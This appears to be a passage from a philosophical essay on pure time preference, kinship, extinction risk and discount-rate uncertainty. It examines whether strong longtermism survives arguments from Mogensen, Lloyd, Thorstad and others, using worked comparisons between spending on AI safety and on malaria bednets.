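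Kinship also seems to give people no reason to discount the descendants of strangers. A Norwegian deciding between helping Bangladeshis now and helping Bangladeshis in 2150 is probably unrelated to either group. Mogensen responds by asking what humanity as a whole has reason to do. Suppose Hiroko and Nadezhda can save two of three drowning people only by working together, and each has a child in the water. They should save the two children, although neither woman on her own has a special reason to prefer that pair. Similarly, everyone alive today might together have special reason to care about the next generation, since all its members are our children.

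This doesn't allow a steeper discount. Humanity may have no strangers at present, but that is an accident. Mogensen grants that we could still ask how we would treat humans we discovered on another planet. He concludes that very large future populations could still dominate our decisions, and the numbers from the AI example support this. If every far-future life counts for 1/500, $100 of AI safety is worth 0.2 lives on the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives. That is still eight times the bednet figure, though perhaps not the "many times" that strong longtermism needs. On the low estimate of 10¹⁸ lives, the same $100 is worth 2,000 lives.

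Kinship does not undermine the axiological version, because it does not make later lives less valuable. It also has limited bearing on the deontic version, since Mogensen thinks that morality requires some partiality towards nearer kin but only permits most of it. Parents may buy their child an expensive present when the money could have helped children in extreme poverty, but they may also buy a cheaper one and give the difference away. So kinship might excuse many people from putting the far future first, without making it wrong for them to do so.

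### The bunker

Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends Robust Temporalism, the bolder view that nearness in time always strengthens some of our duties, including the duty to save lives. This directly challenges Parfit's method, because time itself strengthens these duties instead of standing in for wealth or kinship.

Lloyd imagines someone who will spend the rest of her life in a bunker with two missile launchers. One missile will kill all 5,000 people in a town five days from now, and the other will kill all 6,000 people in another town in seventy years. She can stop only one. Lloyd reports that many people think she should save the 5,000. With a constant discount rate, that judgement would require a δ of only about 0.26% a year.

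His view is about what the woman ought to do, and he does not claim that 5,000 deaths are worse than 6,000. Most philosophers who reject consequentialism think that people sometimes ought to do something other than bring about the best outcome. Pigou's diagnosis doesn't fit the case very well either. People may picture their own old age dimly, but it is less obvious that they picture 5,000 strangers now more vividly than 6,000 similar strangers in seventy years.

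Lloyd's explanation draws on physics. Nobody can change the past or send a signal faster than light, so each of us can influence only part of space and time, and can have duties only about events within it. People who live at nearly the same time can influence nearly the same events. Lloyd thinks this shared responsibility is a relationship, a little like friendship, and creates special obligations. He denies that the same reasoning would make us neglect people far away in space. If two people in different places need saving at the same moment, the part of the world that each can influence overlaps equally with the rescuer's.

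Beard and Kaczmarek find the explanation hard to believe. If people alive today had owned slaves, they would have owed those slaves reparations, a duty that nobody in the future would have shared. It seems absurd that a duty they only might have shared should strengthen what they owe one another. This is a good objection, and the intuition about the bunker seems more credible than Lloyd's account of it.

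The shape of the discount matters most for longtermism. Under a constant rate, there is some date beyond which saving one person today takes priority over saving a billion. Lloyd thinks no date is remote enough for that, because we owe a general duty to anyone in danger, however distant they are, so the weight we give them must level off above zero.

He suggests that this level could be below 1/500. Using figures from Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 draft, he calculates that a philanthropist should then give to malaria prevention rather than to reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology. But the AI figures in the 2021 paper are much larger. The table applies three possible minimum weights to every far-future life, and its entries can be compared with the 0.025 lives that $100 saves through bednets.

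| Minimum weight | Restricted estimate, lives per $100 | Low estimate | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2 | 2,000 | 2 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000001 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Lloyd's judgement about saving a billion people rules out any weight below one in a billion. Even at that weight, AI safety beats bednets by a factor of 40,000 on the main estimate, though bednets come out ahead on the other two. So strong longtermism still holds under a discount that levels off, for anyone who accepts the vast populations in the main estimate. A sceptic about those populations could use Robust Temporalism to reject the deontic version.

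Beard and Kaczmarek's defence of pure time preference also starts from the fact that we cannot affect the past. In one of their examples, miners are trapped in two shafts, and rescuers can crawl from shaft A to shaft B but not back. Only rescuers in A can reach the miners in A, so they should give those miners priority. Likewise, only we can help people who are alive now. This looks like another case for Parfit's method, since what matters is who else could help. The argument may even favour longtermism, because nobody in the future can prevent an extinction that happens this century.

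They claim that pure time preference only slightly weakens our duty to prevent existential catastrophe, but that depends on the rate. A constant rate of 1% reduces the AI example from 100 lives to 0.004. Their test for when sacrifices are fair also discounts far-future benefits heavily. They think present people need to bear a cost only if the later benefit exceeds what the money would earn at the long-term rate of interest. At 2%, a benefit in 1,000 years would have to be almost 500 million times the cost.

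### What the public and the experts think

Critics of discounting often cite a survey that the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2003. When he asked people to compare a death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, 64% called them equally bad. In another question, 80% preferred saving 100 lives in each of three generations to saving 300 in the present generation and none later.

Lloyd reads the results differently. Someone can think two deaths equally bad and still think that we have a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. Respondents who preferred saving 100 lives in each generation could have been favouring equality, since both options save 300. Other answers in the survey suggest discounting. Asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to be as good as saving 100 this year, the median respondent said 324, which implies a rate of about 1.2% a year.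 In another question, 54% preferred a programme that saves 100 people now and 50 in 25 years to one that saves 55 now and 105 in 25 years, although the second saves ten more lives.

Lloyd rightly calls this evidence limited. Frederick himself worried that merely offering such a choice suggests to people that they ought to discount. Respondents may also have doubted that a programme would save anyone a century from now, in which case they were discounting for uncertainty.

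A zero rate is a minority view among economists. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp et al., 2018) surveyed more than 200 experts, and only 38% agreed with it. Zero was the most common answer, but the median δ was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%, both above the break-even rate. Greaves and MacAskill describe support among economists as reasonably widespread, which is fair if it isn't taken to mean a majority.

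Their claim of an "almost universal" consensus among moral philosophers is harder to check by survey. Nesje and colleagues extended the work to philosophers in 2023, but 29 respondents are too few to show near-unanimity in the profession. The published literature is better evidence, and it mostly supports the claim. Lloyd, who defends pure time preference, lists more than twenty works by philosophers against it and says almost all of his colleagues dismiss his view out of hand.

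Most of the arguments behind this consensus concern the value of later well-being, and they are strong on that question. But philosophers have given much less attention to whether we owe more to people nearer to us in time. When Mogensen wrote his paper, the only sustained philosophical discussion of kinship and discounting he knew of was less than a page in an appendix by Parfit.

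## Discounting for the risk of catastrophe and for uncertainty

Even someone who gives well-being the same weight whenever it occurs has a reason to discount future benefits, because there may be nobody alive to enjoy them. Suppose humanity has the same chance h of going extinct every year. The chance that it survives for t years is very nearly e^(−ht). The expected value of a benefit that depends on people being alive at that date therefore falls exponentially with t, as it would under a constant rate of pure time preference, but because of the risk of extinction rather than a lower weight on later well-being. Sidgwick and Parfit, who both rejected pure time preference, accepted discounting for this kind of uncertainty.

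Stern's 0.1% was a value of h, which Greaves explains covers only causes of extinction other than climate change. At that rate, the risk makes little difference over a century, which humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving, but the chance of surviving a millennium is only 37%. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on an effective altruism forum, puts the chance of lasting 10,000 years at less than one in 22,000. The post calls that intuitively much too low and cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Stern exaggerated the risk at least tenfold. At 0.01% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a millennium and a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years.

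Cowen's view is closer to Stern's. According to Schmidt and Barrett's *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2023), he thinks extinction is likely enough in any given year that we should focus on the next few millennia. They call this "medium longtermism", as opposed to a "full" version that extends millions or billions of years ahead. At h = 0.1%, 95% of humanity's expected future falls within the next 3,000 years, but 90% of the total comes after the first century, which is when the far future begins on Greaves and MacAskill's definition.

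### Is the risk already in the figures?

An expected number of future lives is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probability, so it already allows for futures in which humanity dies out early. If Greaves and MacAskill's estimates are expected numbers, discounting them for extinction counts the same risk twice.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks their figures leave out most of the risk (*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, 2023). He calculates that a constant 1% risk of extinction per century lowers the restricted estimate from 10¹⁴ lives to 10¹², and that a 20% risk lowers it to 4 × 10¹⁰.

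The restricted estimate includes some risk, but very little, because a species that lasts a million years on average faces a risk of about 0.01% a century. Greaves and MacAskill also assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. If that risk recurred every century, the expected number of lives would be about 10¹³, so their figure of 10¹⁴ requires the risk to fall at least tenfold after this century. The charge of double counting is therefore correct in principle, but it protects their estimate only if one expects later centuries to be very safe.

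### Thorstad's model

Many people who work on these risks think they are far higher than 0.1% a century. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) by 2100. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses a model he takes from Ord to argue that higher risk makes preventing such a catastrophe less important, although the opposite inference seems natural.

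Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth v, that the risk of extinction is p in each century, and that nothing of value follows extinction. Humanity survives i centuries with probability (1 − p)^i. The total expected value of all centuries, including this one, is then v(1 − p)/p, which is 4v if p is 20% and 999v if p is 0.1%.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks alone.

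1. The chance of surviving this century rises by fp.
2. Survival is worth v for this century and v(1 − p)/p for everything afterwards, or v/p altogether.
3. The cut is therefore worth fp × v/p, which is fv.

The value of removing a given fraction of this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper gives the intuition that if the risk is high, the future we save is probably short, and if it is low, there is little risk to remove. Eliminating all of this century's risk is worth only one century. Removing a given number of percentage points, however, is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.5v when p is 2%, but 0.05v when p is 20%.

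These values may not be astronomical, but a century of ten billion lives is still worth a great deal. At p = 20%, with Greaves and MacAskill's other inputs unchanged, $100 of AI safety yields 0.04 lives after this century, 1.6 times the 0.025 lives from bednets. But those inputs include an AI risk of only 0.1%, which is oddly low if the total risk is 20%. If AI accounts for half the total, and $1 billion still removes 1% of the AI risk, the same $100 yields 4 lives, or 160 times the bednet figure. Removing 1% of such a large risk may be harder, but a pessimist whose main worry is AI could still accept Thorstad's model and remain a strong longtermist.

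Thorstad tries several ways of making the future more valuable. If the risk falls by 10% in every century, not only this one, the gain at p = 20% is only five ninths of v. Even a 90% cut in every century is worth just 45v. He also considers cases where later centuries are worth more than this one, perhaps because they hold more people. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk alone.

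| Value of the Nth century | p = 20% | p = 2% | p = 0.2% | p = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| N × v | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| N² × v | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| N³ × v | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth raises every figure, but it raises them far more when the risk is low. The last row roughly fits a civilisation that settles space in all directions at a constant speed, though Thorstad points out that such an expansion would have to start soon to be worth this much. In a related model of Tarsney's, humanity begins settling the stars in a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light. On Tarsney's assumptions, $1 million spent on preventing extinction beats the same sum spent on global health if the later extinction risk is below about 0.0135% a year. Thorstad slows the expansion by giving settlers a thousand years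 to fill each new planet before they move on, and the risk then has to be below 0.00145% a year.

Thorstad also thinks that opponents of longtermism could appeal to high extinction risk instead of pure time preference. A risk of 20% a century is about 0.22% a year, not far below the 0.3% a year at which AI safety only matches bednets on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted inputs. A critic who accepts a 20% risk and expects it to persist therefore has little need for pure time preference.

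### The time of perils

Most pessimists about extinction risk do not expect it to stay high. They think humanity is passing through a time of perils, after which the risk will be very low. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, and let v be the value of one century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth still raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, but survival is worth 1,000v instead of the 5v it would be worth if the risk stayed at 20%. The cut is therefore worth 20v instead of 0.1v.

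If the perils last longer, humanity must also survive the remaining dangerous centuries, so the benefit shrinks by about a fifth for each extra one. The first column below applies Thorstad's formula to a single perilous century, and the others are his own figures. (His text gives 160v for two centuries followed by a 0.1% risk, but his table and formula give 16v.)

| Later risk per century | 1 perilous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
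|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The period of high risk must be short and the risk afterwards tiny, and Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reason to expect both. Pessimists think the risk is high because new technology is so destructive, but future technology will probably be even more powerful. He examines three arguments that the risk will fall anyway.

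One argument that risk will fall appeals to growing wisdom. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought our power had outrun our wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity will become more patient and united. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a huge fall in risk. He points out that at least two countries already contain over 15% of the world's people, so uniting everyone would multiply the population whose safety those governments care about by less than seven.

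Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model provides a more precise mechanism. As people get richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources well moves workers and research into safety. Under some conditions, the risk then falls quickly enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis. But consumption drives risk in the model, whereas pessimists mostly fear technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it. And each country would prefer others to pay for safety, so real societies may spend much less on it than is optimal in the model.

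The remaining argument is that humanity will be safer once it lives on many planets. That would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes at only one in 10,000 this century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI that had already taken control of Earth.

He leaves out the argument that AI might end the time of perils, for instance if a single system managed every other risk. This is a large omission because his critics rely on that argument. *Extinction risk and longtermism* distinguishes dangers that last as long as we are exposed to them, such as asteroids, from dangers we pass through once. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone, but if humanity survives its arrival, that danger may largely be over. A benign system might then remove the other dangers. The post gives a 5% to 10% chance that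 something will secure humanity's long-term survival, a figure its author calls a subjective judgement.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that even a 1% credence in enormous stakes makes the expected stakes enormous, so the arguments for the time of perils can matter even if they are "inconclusive", as Thorstad's paper finds. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) reasons similarly in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. If there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after escaping a given catastrophe, then preventing that catastrophe is 100 times less valuable than if both were certain. That reduction hardly matters if the future might hold 10⁵² people.

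Thorstad has granted that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils gives astronomical value on many assumptions, but he denies that critics may assume such a probability without argument. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, posted in December 2025, he lists what the strong version combines: risk is now 10% to 20% a century, it will fall within a few centuries by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000, and it will stay low for a million or even a billion years. He compares this with the hypothesis that everyone in the future will be tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols, which we can give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ without a proof. He adds that longtermists also use small probabilities to answer other objections, and each use lowers the expected value by several orders of magnitude.

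Chappell replied under the post that the 1% was only an illustration, and that endless carols are far less credible than a time of perils. Chappell is right about the logic, since showing that a hypothesis is unproven does not make its probability negligible. But a 1% chance of a time of perils adds less to the value of reducing risk now than it seems to. If there is a 1% chance that risk per century falls from 20% to 0.1% after this century, and it otherwise stays at 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.3v. If the later risk is 0.01% instead, the cut is worth 2.1v. For the cut to be worth thousands of centuries, the later risk would have to be well below one in a million per century.

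Longtermists do not need the risk to fall suddenly, however. It need only fall in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived, as one commenter on Chappell's post realised. The commenter had first objected that anyone who believes in a vast future must think extinction almost impossible in each later century, which also looks overconfident, but then withdrew the objection. If the risk were 20% this century, 10% in the next, 6.7% in the one after, and so on, humanity would have about a 14% chance of surviving a million years, and could expect about 1,700 centuries within that time instead of four. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth more than 40v. This assumption still leaves a risk of one in 50,000 in the ten-thousandth century, so it is much easier to believe than Thorstad's strong version, and it seems to be the best answer to him.

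### When nobody knows the rate

The disagreement about future risk is a reason not to settle on a single discount rate. Weitzman argued in 1998 that people who are unsure of the right rate should average the discount factors, not the rates. Suppose someone finds Stern's 1.4% and Weitzman's 6% equally credible as rates for money. A trillion dollars of damage in 100 years has a present value of $247 billion at Stern's rate and $2.5 billion at Weitzman's. The average of these values is about $125 billion. Averaging the rates instead gives 3.7%, and at that rate the present value is only $25 billion.

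The $125 billion corresponds to a single rate of about 2.1% a year. Over 500 years the rate is 1.5%, and over longer periods it keeps falling towards 1.4%, because the 6% possibility soon adds almost nothing to the average. Greaves reports that Weitzman later applied this method to the opinions of 2,160 economists.

The economist Christian Gollier found in 2004 that a similar calculation leads to the opposite conclusion. He calculated how much money invested today would be worth in the future. Over a century, a dollar grows to about $4 at 1.4% and to about $403 at 6%. The average is $204, which corresponds to a rate of 5.3%. Over longer periods this rate rises towards 6%, because the higher rate dominates the average. By this method, the trillion dollars of damage has a present value of only about $5 billion, although the uncertainty is the same.

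Greaves explains that the fundamental test is whether a project raises expected well-being, rather than how it fares on either average. That depends on how much good a pound does now and later in each possible future. Weitzman's method gives the right answer if a pound now does the same good in every possible future and his discount factors correctly measure the good that later money would do. Gollier's average gives most weight to futures with high returns, but people will probably be rich in those futures and have less use for the money. Economists now widely agree that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct, though they still dispute the reasons and the exact conditions.

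The puzzle does not arise for extinction risk, because here the discount factor is the probability that humanity survives, and probability theory requires us to average that probability over the possible risks. Suppose someone gives equal credence to annual extinction risks of h = 0.1% and h = 0.001%. Humanity's expected survival is 1,000 years in the first case and 100,000 in the second, so overall it is 50,500 years. Averaging the two risks first gives h = 0.0505% and an expected survival of about 1,980 years, which is too low by a factor of more than 25.

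The mistake greatly lowers the estimate in the AI example. With the restricted estimate's 100 million new lives a year, correctly averaging the survival chances gives about 5 lives per $100, or 200 times what bednets achieve. Averaging the risks instead gives 0.19 lives, less than eight times what bednets achieve.

When the risk of catastrophe is uncertain, the effective discount rate falls over time even if the true risk never changes. Humanity is more likely to last 10,000 years if the risk is low, so anyone alive then would have strong evidence that it was low. Greaves warns that falling rates can lead later planners to overturn earlier plans. That need not happen here, because the relative weights of any two later dates stay the same if planners update their beliefs in light of humanity's survival.

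### Why extinction risk is not δ

Evidence other than survival should also change h, such as better estimates of the danger from AI or engineered pandemics. But no discovery about asteroids or pathogens bears on whether later well-being matters less. Someone who learned for certain that humanity would be alive in 1,000 years should stop discounting for extinction up to that date, but would still discount at δ if they accepted pure time preference.

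People can also reduce h. A government that makes extinction less likely gives itself more reason to invest in everything else that brings benefits later. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a paper on an economic model of altruism between generations, warns that, conversely, a greater danger of extinction makes a society more impatient and so less willing to pay to prevent it. The paper recommends treaties and other institutions that would commit societies to a longer view. In Thorstad's simple model, this paradox holds for projects that remove a fixed number of percentage points of risk, but not for those that remove a fixed fraction of it.

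Extinction risk also gives us no reason to neglect people who will exist. If a leak of nuclear waste would poison a town in 1,000 years, an annual extinction risk of h = 0.1% means there is a 63% chance that nobody will be there to suffer. If the townspeople are there, their suffering matters as much as ours. Pure time preference at the same rate would discount their suffering by 63% even if we were certain they would exist.

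For the same reason, h should not include every catastrophe. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that a nuclear war might kill most people but not everyone, and that the survivors' descendants might live on for a very long time. Other animals could also outlive us, and some of what we do now will affect them for thousands of years, so the chance of human extinction is no reason to discount harm to them.
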